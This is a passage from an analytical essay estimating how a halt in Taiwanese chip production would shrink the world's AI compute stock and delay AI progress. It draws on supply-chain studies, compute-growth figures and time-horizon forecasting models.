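short-run loss ≤ x × value of all final goods that need it

The second line includes goods that need the input only indirectly, because one of their parts contains it. For a 5% loss in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits, the long-run cost is about $25 billion. In the short run, the same loss could stop 5% of the production of final goods worth $5 trillion, which would cost $250 billion.

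The short-run figure is an upper limit on the loss. The loss reaches that limit when every maker of a product needs the same missing input, and is smaller if some have other suppliers or use different designs. Between the short run and the long run, as prices rise, the remaining chips go to the buyers who value them most. Elliott and Jackson show that this reallocation helps more when the products made with the chips vary widely in value. Products made with advanced chips do, but reallocation would help little if nearly all the production lines that can make AI chips had stopped.

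Bloomberg Economics in effect applies the short-run rule for a whole year, since it assumes that production falls in line with the supply of chips. That is probably too pessimistic for cars, because carmakers could redesign some parts and find other suppliers within a year. It is more realistic for AI servers. A rack is useless without processors, so a halt in chip production would also delay spending on memory, networking and cooling.

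### How the 2011 earthquake spread through suppliers

Researchers could test these ideas on the 2011 Japanese earthquake because they could see which companies bought from suppliers in the disaster area. According to Elliott and Jackson's summary, a 2021 study by Vasco Carvalho and three co-authors estimates that the earthquake reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points, and local damage explains less than 0.1 points of that. On those numbers, roughly four-fifths of the loss came from outside the disaster area.

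Morales (2025), in *Supply Chain Resilience and the Effects of Economic Shocks*, summarises the same study differently, attributing half of the total impact to companies up to four supply-chain steps from the affected firms. The indirect losses, which faded slowly over the following year, were at least as large as the direct ones by either account.

Morales also describes Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat's earlier study of American companies hit by natural disasters. For every dollar of sales an affected company lost, its customers lost $2.40 on average. The effect was strongest when the supplier made specialised or research-intensive products, a description that fits AI chips well.

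Companies replaced inputs more easily when they had longer to adjust. Barrot and Sauvagnat found almost no substitution between inputs over a quarter, whereas Carvalho and his co-authors found some over a year. These studies are good evidence that the effects of a local disaster can spread through supply chains, but they don't show how large the loss from Taiwan would be. The Japanese disaster area made a varied mix of goods, and most companies elsewhere could eventually find other suppliers, but buyers of AI chips would have far fewer alternatives.

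### Capacity outside Taiwan

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production of 4-nanometre chips there in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. The company originally planned for the fab to produce 20,000 wafers a month, about an eighth of TSMC's current target for 3-nanometre chips alone. In 2023 Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told Hunter that Arizona would provide a "small, single-digit percentage" of the company's capacity. A second fab, for 3-nanometre chips, was due to start production in 2027.

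Weak demand slowed the expansion. Mickle reports that chips made in the United States cost over 25% more, and that customers were reluctant to pay extra for chips a generation behind those made in Taiwan. Under pressure from the Trump administration, TSMC then promised to invest another $100 billion and agreed to buy land for at least five more plants.

Packaging is a more immediate problem, because Arizona's chips still depend on Taiwan for it. The United States has less than 3% of the world's capacity for assembly, testing and packaging, measured by revenue, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025). The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona that will work with TSMC, but it does not expect to start production until 2028. Intel might be able to help with its advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but it would first have to adapt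 them to chips designed for TSMC's process.

Other companies could also contribute:

- Samsung already makes advanced chips in South Korea. It announced a fab at Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but later moved the date to 2026. The fab had no large customer until Tesla signed a contract in July 2025.
- Intel began volume production with its newest process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for its own processors. Nvidia has since invested $5 billion in the company, and Apple has been evaluating its factories.
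- Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with support from the Japanese government, made its first 2-nanometre prototypes in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. It has never run a large fab.

These alternatives would be most useful after an earthquake in Taiwan or a short blockade. In a war between the United States and China, Samsung's Korean fabs and SK Hynix's memory plants would be close to the fighting and could lose their own shipping routes.

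Developers would also need designs that the surviving fabs could make. Moving a chip to Samsung or Intel would probably take a year or more. TSMC's Arizona site uses the company's own processes, so it can make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were designed for a 4-nanometre process, without a new layout. The newer Rubin generation, however, needs a 3-nanometre process. If Taiwan's output were suddenly lost, the quickest way to replace Rubin chips might be to make more Blackwell chips, provided a company could package them.

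To expand much further, manufacturers would need EUV machines. The number required for a given output is roughly

N = W × L / (720 × h × a)

where W is the number of wafers a month, L is the number of EUV exposures each wafer needs, h is the number of exposures a machine makes in an hour, a is the share of the time it is working, and 720 is the number of hours in a month. TSMC's target for 3-nanometre chips is 165,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needs 20 exposures and a machine makes 120 an hour for 70% of the time, N is about 55. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, so at that rate it would need about 15 months to supply enough for these lines, and considerably longer to replace the 2-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines as well.

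These rough assumptions suggest that waiting for EUV machines would delay a rebuild by a few years at most. Customers often wait a year or more for a machine, then need months to install it. ASML could redirect machines it was already building for Taiwan to fabs elsewhere. Trained staff might be harder to find than machines, because TSMC relied on experienced engineers from Taiwan to get its Arizona site running.

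Planned investment would gradually reduce the problem. ITIF expects the United States to make nearly 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032 if companies carry out all their plans. Mickle reports that SEMI, a trade association, expects the country's share of all chip production to be only about 10% in 2030, much the same as in 2020, because other countries are building fabs too.

### Twenty months or fifteen years

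The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* presents two very different estimates. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Twenty months is plausible only as an estimate of the technology gap. TSMC started volume production of 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022 and of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so 20 months is less than the time between those two generations. Samsung and Intel already have processes near the leading edge and could perhaps match the quality of TSMC's current chips in that time. Making as many chips as TSMC would take them much longer, because they would have to build and equip many new fabs.

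The 15-year figure comes from a 2022 discussion among chip-policy specialists, who made much more pessimistic assumptions. They expected the world to lose Taiwan's engineers as well as its fabs, and thought factories in other countries would struggle without Taiwanese materials. On this view, countries with enough money could replace the buildings within a few years but would need decades to rebuild the know-how.

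A fall in world chip output to the level of the early 2000s is hard to reconcile with Taiwan's share of production, because more than four-fifths of the world's fab capacity would remain if only Taiwan stopped. Output could fall that far only if many fabs elsewhere also stopped and stayed idle for years. A lack of Taiwanese materials might well stop some of them for a while, but chipmakers found other sources of resin in 1993 and neon in 2022 within months. A lag of 15 years is more believable for matching everything TSMC could do at the leading edge, especially if its engineers could not leave Taiwan.

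Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough capacity to replace Taiwan's production. They describe their assumptions about machines, permits and workers as optimistic. But AI developers would not need to replace all of Taiwan's production, because they could take over lines that now make phone and PC chips in Arizona, South Korea and elsewhere. If a war destroyed the Taiwanese fabs but left South Korea's memory plants and ASML working, a reasonable guess is that modest supplies of AI chips would resume within one to two years and output would return to its old level after three to five. If the war also stopped Korean memory production or kept TSMC's engineers from working abroad, full recovery would probably take at least five years.

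## What a halt in production does to the world's AI compute

If chip production stopped, the compute available to developers would depend on the size of the stock of installed chips, how long the chips lasted and, most of all, how fast the stock had been growing just before the halt.

### The size and growth of the stock

Epoch AI estimates the stock by adding up the AI chips that the main designers have sold since 2022. It converts each chip to H100 equivalents by comparing its peak 8-bit operations per second with those of an Nvidia H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the estimates for particular chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

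By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled during the year, so chips sold in 2025 made up about two-thirds of it. Some of the chips sold by then were not yet installed. About 16 million H100 equivalents were running if chips take three months to go from sale to service, or about 12 million if they take six.

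Growth has slowed a little since then. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. It also sees signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

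The rate of 2.5 describes the flow of new chips, but the stock grows at nearly the same rate once the flow has grown steadily for several years. Li's separate estimate in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* supports this, putting the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. Carrying the 2025 figures forward at 2.5 times a year gives roughly 50 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of what all companies together had sold by the end of 2025.

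### A year without nine-tenths of the new chips

The stock after a year of disruption is

S₁ = S₀ + (1 − x)F − R

where S₀ is the stock at the start, F is the flow that companies had planned for the year, x is the share of that flow they lose, and R is the computing power of the chips that fail or retire.

If the world's stock of AI compute starts at 100 units and grows at the current rate, it will reach 250 in a year, so 150 units are due to be added. Losing Taiwan would cut the supply of new AI chips by about 90%. With a 90% cut and no chip failures, only 15 units would be added, and the stock would end the year at 115 instead of 250. At the 2025 growth rate, it would end the year at 120 instead of 300.

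A year after production stopped, the world would have 15% more compute than when it stopped, but 54% less than planned. Without the halt, compute was expected to pass that level in eight weeks.

A halt does more damage when growth is fast, because more of next year's compute has yet to be made. If the stock would have multiplied by g, the shortfall as a share of the planned stock is

shortfall = x(g − 1)/g

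If an industry planned to add 20% to its stock, losing 90% of a year's production would leave it only 15% short of the planned total. With planned growth of 50%, the shortfall would be 30%. This is one reason experience with cars or phones is a poor guide to AI. After a year without new cars, the world would have almost as many as before, but most of the AI compute planned for the end of 2027 doesn't exist yet.

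The year-end figures overstate how much computing developers would lose during the year, because the planned chips would have arrived gradually, with more in the later months. Averaged over the year, the stock would be about 106 instead of 164, or 35% lower. This average better measures how many operations developers could run during the year, while the year-end figure shows the stock they would have afterwards.

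### Chips that fail and chips that retire

There is little public evidence on how often AI chips fail. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. If every one of these faults had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would have been lost in a year at that rate. Some would have worked again after a reset or repair, so the permanent loss was probably lower. A failure rate of 5% a year, a rough guess, would lower the stock in the example from 115 to 110.

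Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. The difference hardly matters in a short halt but matters a great deal in a long one, because most of the stock is new. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than two years old provide only about 16% of the computing power. If every chip stopped working after three years and no new ones arrived, the stock would lose about 10% of its original computing power in the first year, another 26% in the second, and the rest in the third. If chips lasted six years, the stock would lose only about 6% over the same three years.

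Many chips leave frontier work because better ones are available, though, not because they have worn out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and such chips often stay in use for other work. With few new chips to replace them, owners would have much less reason to retire old ones. How long chips stayed in use would then depend more on when they failed than on when they became uncompetitive, and nobody has yet run a large AI fleet long enough to know how long the chips can last.

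Keeping old chips in use longer would therefore prevent a loss in the later years of a halt, but it would add little in the first year, because chips more than three years old provide only about 6% of the stock's computing power.

### Chips on their way to data centres

Chips that had already left Taiwan would reduce the effect of a halt in the first months. Epoch AI's figures imply that 4 to 8 million H100 equivalents had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and Epoch AI says the company had cut this to weeks by late 2025. However, Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, so the full delay from sale to use is longer than the installation time.

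Suppose these chips cover the first three months of planned installations, which add 26 to the starting stock of 100. The other nine months would have added 124, but only 10% of that still arrives, so the stock reaches 138, or 133 after subtracting 5 for failures. If there were enough chips for six months, it would reach about 162 after failures.

So 115 is a harsh estimate for the first year, and about 133 is more realistic if the chips outside Taiwan can still go to data centres. The usable stock of chips would be larger if many were sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, and smaller if a blockade trapped finished chips on the island or if their servers could not be assembled without other Taiwanese parts. This stock could add to compute only once, because developers would have installed all of it by the second year.

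### A slow recovery

A short stoppage does less harm, but how much less depends on the rate at which production resumes. Suppose output falls by 90% for six months and then recovers at once. If the factories return to the planned rate, including the expansion planned for those six months, the stock in the example ends the year at about 198. If they resume at the rate they had reached before the stoppage, it ends at about 152. The first outcome is plausible only if companies kept installing new machines during the stoppage, which they could hardly do in a blockade.

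For a longer disruption, suppose that 15 units of new compute arrive in the first year, 30 in the second and 60 in the third. The industry added 60 units in the year before the halt, so production is back to its old level in the third year. That is near the optimistic end of the three to five years that seemed reasonable for replacing destroyed Taiwanese fabs. The table compares this scenario with two possible paths without a disruption, and leaves out failures and chips in transit.

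| Years after the halt | Stock with the halt | Planned stock, growing 2.5× every year | Planned stock, growing 2.5×, then 2×, then 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 145 | 625 | 500 |
| 3 | 205 | 1,563 | 750 |

The gap keeps widening while production recovers, because factories would have kept expanding without the halt. After three years, the stock of compute is 13% of what it would have been on the faster path and 27% of what it would have been on the slower one.

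It may be fairer to compare a halt with the slower path. Epoch AI warns that spending on AI chips and data centres is not guaranteed to keep growing rapidly after 2026. If that growth slows, a forecaster who assumes that 2.5-fold growth would have continued for years will overestimate how much compute a halt would remove. The error would be small in the first year, since companies have already ordered many of the chips.

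### Lost production compared with destroyed data centres

In the example, the industry is adding about 92 chips a year when the disruption begins. If an attack on data centres destroyed 5% of the stock while production continued, the loss would equal less than three weeks of additions at that rate, and a year later the world would have 245 chips instead of 250.

Replacing the same 5% would take more than five months if only a tenth of the planned chips were arriving, and every replacement chip would be one fewer for growth. If production had stopped, nobody could replace the destroyed chips.

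| Event | Stock just afterwards | Stock a year later |
|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 100 | 250 |
| 5% of chips destroyed, production continues | 95 | 245 |
| 90% of production lost | 100 | 115 |
| 5% of chips destroyed and 90% of production lost | 95 | 110 |
| All chips destroyed, production continues | 0 | 150 |

The last row is unrealistic, but it shows how much of the growth in compute comes from new chips. If every AI chip in the world disappeared while production continued as planned, the world would have more compute after ten months than if it had kept all its chips and lost 90% of production. It would have far less compute in the meantime, and companies with no working chips would struggle to pay for new ones.

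Destroying even 5% of the stock would be difficult. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest sites at the end of 2025, held about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3% of the world's running AI compute. The Amazon sites that Iran hit in 2026 held almost none of it. But Epoch AI found that the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the world's stock has grown.

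A loss that hardly affects the world total can still be severe for one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, so New Carlisle provided around 40% of its compute. If production continued, Anthropic might rent or buy replacements within months at a high price, but during a halt it would have to get them from the chips other companies already had.

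### Getting more from the chips that remain

Developers could also try to get more work from the chips they already have. In estimating training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed during pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. Raising the average from 25% to 30% would yield a fifth more work. In the example, this would add slightly more computing capacity than all the new chips that arrive in the first year.

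Such gains would be hard to get quickly. Chips fall short of peak speed largely because they wait for data from memory or from one another, and developers already have strong reasons to reduce these delays. Developers also use some of the quiet hours already. Anthropic, for example, schedules training around periods of peak customer demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each nominal operation can be made to yield more useful work. But part of that gain probably came from newer chips with faster memory, and that source of improvement would end when production did.

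### Moving compute from users to research

Developers have a larger reserve in the compute they use to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and about half for research and development, including training, according to Epoch AI. Research and development took a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

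Both splits may be out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so customers may now take a larger share of its compute. The boundary has also become less clear because researchers increasingly use AI agents. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

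Suppose a developer gives half its compute to research, and its total compute follows the same path as the world's, growing from 100 to 115 over a year instead of to 250. It had planned to increase its research compute from 50 to 125. With an even split, it would have about 58 after a year, 54% below the plan. If it gave three-quarters to research, it would have 86, or 31% below the plan. By raising the research share gradually to three-quarters, it could keep research exactly on plan for the first six months. After a year, it could not meet the plan even by cutting off every customer, because its total compute of 115 would be less than the 125 planned for research.

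The compute available to customers would fall from 50 to 29, instead of rising to 125 as the developer had planned. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

The developer would also need the income. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company with bills of that size could not give up most of its sales for long unless investors or a government made up the difference. But it could raise prices, and its customers would have trouble finding a cheaper rival if every developer was short of chips. Hourly GPU rents had already risen by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, without any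 halt in production. A developer's revenue might therefore fall by a much smaller percentage than the number of requests it serves, at least for businesses that depend on its models.

Developers can also shift compute within research. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for experiments and other research, rather than for the final training runs of the models it released. In a shortage, a company could cancel hundreds of smaller trials to protect one large training run, or delay the large run to continue the trials.

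## From less compute to slower progress

How much a chip shortage would slow AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from computing power. A model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) implies that losing 90% of new chips for a year would set AI back by about ten months. But the model assumes that extra research labour, human or artificial, can't make up for missing compute. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems are already speeding up AI research, in which case the delay could be about half as long.

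### A model that ties ability to compute

The model forecasts the *time horizon*, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled every seven months.

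Whitfill and colleagues connect this trend to compute in four steps.

1. Ability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If Y is the time horizon, C the number of operations used in training and A the efficiency, then Y = F(A × C) for some function F. A new method that gives the same result with half the operations doubles A.
2. Efficiency improves through experiments, which need compute of their own, E. The rate of improvement is dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly.
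3. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly.
4. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Then

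growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, doubling training compute would lengthen the time horizon by 37% if the algorithms stayed the same. About half of progress would come from larger training runs and half from better algorithms, but growth in compute would drive both. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast.

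### The test on two model families

If ε is constant, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks.

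This gave them 30 data points. They fitted one slope to all of them, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. That slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, probably because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, whereas developers usually give larger models more. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. The result supports the model, but two families are a small sample, and a slightly curved line fitted even better. On the curved line, each gain in ability needs a larger increase in compute than the last, so a shortage would cause longer delays.

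Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported by the news site The Information. Those forecasts imply that OpenAI's compute will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 if the old trend continued, but in 2033 with the slower growth in compute. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown begins.

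If compute returned to its normal growth rate after a temporary halt, every later milestone would be late by the same number of months.

### What losing 90% of new chips would cost

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it had been due to triple again but developers lost 90% of the new chips, it would grow only 1.2 times. The share of normal progress that remains is

ln 1.2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.17

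or about one sixth. A doubling time of seven months would stretch to about 42 months. In a year, AI would make only about two months' worth of normal progress, so it would end the year ten months behind.

The table applies the same formula to the examples of chip stocks worked out earlier. Compute starts at 100 in every case.

| Case | Compute at the end | Planned compute | Share of normal progress | Delay |
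|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% loss for a year, growth as in 2025 | 120 | 300 | 17% | 10 months |
| 90% loss for a year, current growth | 115 | 250 | 15% | 10 months |
| The same, with three months of chips in transit and some failures | 133 | 250 | 31% | 8 months |
| 90% loss for six months, then the planned rate of production | 198 | 250 | 75% | 3 months |
| Production returns to its old level in the third year | 205 | 1,563 | 26% | 27 months |

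AI models' time horizons doubled every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025, and recent progress has been faster. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, four times GPT-5's figure six months earlier. That implies a doubling time of three months, though two models are not enough to establish a trend. In April, Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at four months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at four and a half. By November, METR's researchers were finding it harder to measure abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

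The delay in months is the same whatever the doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, the 90% loss would stretch the doubling time to 24 months, and a one-year halt would still cause a ten-month delay. But because more progress would normally happen in those ten months, the time horizon would end up nearly six times shorter than it otherwise would have been, compared with 2.7 times shorter with a seven-month doubling time.

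### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that algorithms soon settle into their new, slower rate of improvement. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this takes only months while compute is growing fast. After a sudden stop it would take years, because experimental compute would hardly be growing. If doubling the experiments speeds up research by 40% to 100%, their equation implies that algorithms would still improve at roughly 70% to 85% of their normal pace in the first year after a halt, and AI would end that year only six or seven months behind. The rest of the ten-month delay would come later, because researchers would have used up the easier ideas and have too little compute to find harder ones at the old pace.

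The model also leaves out the time it takes to train, test and release an AI system. Systems already in training when chip production stopped would still come out, so the public might not notice a slowdown for some months. A recovery would take just as long to notice.

Using the world's compute stock to represent one developer's research compute is a larger source of error. The developer in the earlier example, which moved compute from customers to research, would raise its research compute from 50 to 86 units instead of the planned 125. The formula would then give a delay of five months. The developer could not repeat this in a second year, because it would have few customers left to cut off. A developer's delay would also depend on how many of the remaining chips it could get.

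None of the data come from a period when compute nearly stopped growing, so applying the model to a halt means extrapolating well beyond the data. The model also fits recent years less well than it fits the years before 2024. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

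*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that compute costs did not grow faster during this period and concludes that AI ability depends less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues suggest. That is a fair objection to strict proportionality. But much of the speed-up came from a new way of using reinforcement learning, and forecasters can't count on researchers making another such discovery during a halt.

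### Whether research labour can replace chips

Whitfill and colleagues also considered the case where human researchers contribute to better algorithms. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, they found that halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same estimates, a one-year loss of 90% of new chips would delay progress by about eight months instead of ten. The difference is small because a company's human workforce can't grow very fast, but AI systems that do research could multiply much faster.

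How much extra researchers would help depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and labour, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies raise the ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers short of chips could, for example, design their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers would mostly wait for chips to test their ideas.

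The table shows what a tenfold increase in research labour would do if compute stayed fixed and the two inputs had equal weight.

| σ | Relationship | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | None |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8 times |
| 1 | In between | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 4.6 times |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two ways of measuring research compute gave incompatible results. When they measured it in operations, σ was 2.58, which means the inputs were strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its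 largest models, σ was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

The answers differ because, relative to wages, operations became much cheaper while full-scale experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more operations per employee, as they would if compute could replace labour. But they also kept paying for full-scale experiments as rapid growth in model size pushed up the price of each one, which suggests that labour was a poor replacement.

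Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption especially weakens the lower estimate, because it makes the number of full-scale experiments constant.

If algorithmic progress depends on full-scale experiments, though, a halt might not slow it much. Models would grow more slowly, so each experiment would need less compute than planned, and developers might run about as many as before. They would then mainly lose the gains from larger training runs. However, AI researchers could add very little, because they would need more experiments to test their ideas.

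### The case for software-only acceleration

*Software-only acceleration* means that AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress gets faster without more chips. It could work through a feedback loop in which better algorithms let a developer run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If the loop were strong enough, a halt in chip production would slow AI progress much less than the compute model implies.

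Whitfill and Wu worked out when the loop would keep accelerating after AI could fully replace human researchers. If compute and labour are complements, it does so only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. If the two are substitutes, λ/β has to be greater than 1, meaning that each improvement has to add more research capacity than it takes to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95, which is below 1 but too close to it to rule out an acceleration.

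The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

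*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. That conflicts with the assumption that compute alone determines the pace of progress, unless Anthropic's experimental compute grew much faster than its training compute.

METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. METR also disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions about the causes.

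In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how productive AI would have to make researchers to double the overall rate of progress. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software progress has to become two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for software progress, the effect of labour alone follows its square root, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as productive, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees have informally reported.

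METR's earlier evidence was weaker. In a July note, METR (2026) considered a case in which AI let Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much code. If coding had taken half of their time and the new code was as useful as the old, researchers would be 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5) under a standard economic formula. That is well below ten, but it leaves out any help with tasks other than coding.

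If AI's contribution keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that schedule, a halt in chip production might come too late to matter much, because developers would keep the chips they had already installed. But a simple extrapolation is a weak basis for a forecast, and these effects have been hard to predict over the past year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

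### Why a shortage would still slow AI researchers

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more compute for experiments. It had a good reason to do so, since AI was helping them come up with more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

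software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% makes AI responsible for about 44% of the acceleration. This assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute without paying ever higher prices for it. If it couldn't, AI's share would be larger.

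METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If Tadepalli is right, that may be because Anthropic could keep adding research compute. If chip production halted, Anthropic could add research compute only by taking chips from training, customers or other companies.

AI agents that do research use the same chips as the experiments they propose. If a developer's stock of chips is fixed, running more agents leaves less compute for experiments. More efficient algorithms would ease this tradeoff but not remove it.

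METR examined only Anthropic, so its findings may not hold for other companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models, and that METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Companies may also differ in how much of their research they delegate to AI, so Anthropic's speed-up may not apply to the whole industry.

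A rough calculation shows what the speed-up would mean for a halt. Suppose that software and training compute once contributed equally to progress, and that AI has since tripled the pace of software progress. Overall progress has then doubled, and software supplies three-quarters of it. In the example of a one-year loss of 90% of new chips, compute averages 35% less than planned over the year. In Greenblatt's formula this slows software progress by about 18%, provided the amount of labour stays on plan. Training compute adds only about 15% of its usual contribution. Together these give

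0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.65

so AI would make about 65% of the expected progress and end the year four months behind. If the shortage reduced AI labour by 35% as well, the delay would be closer to six months. The gap would go on widening for a while after production resumed, because developers would still have less than half of the compute they had planned.

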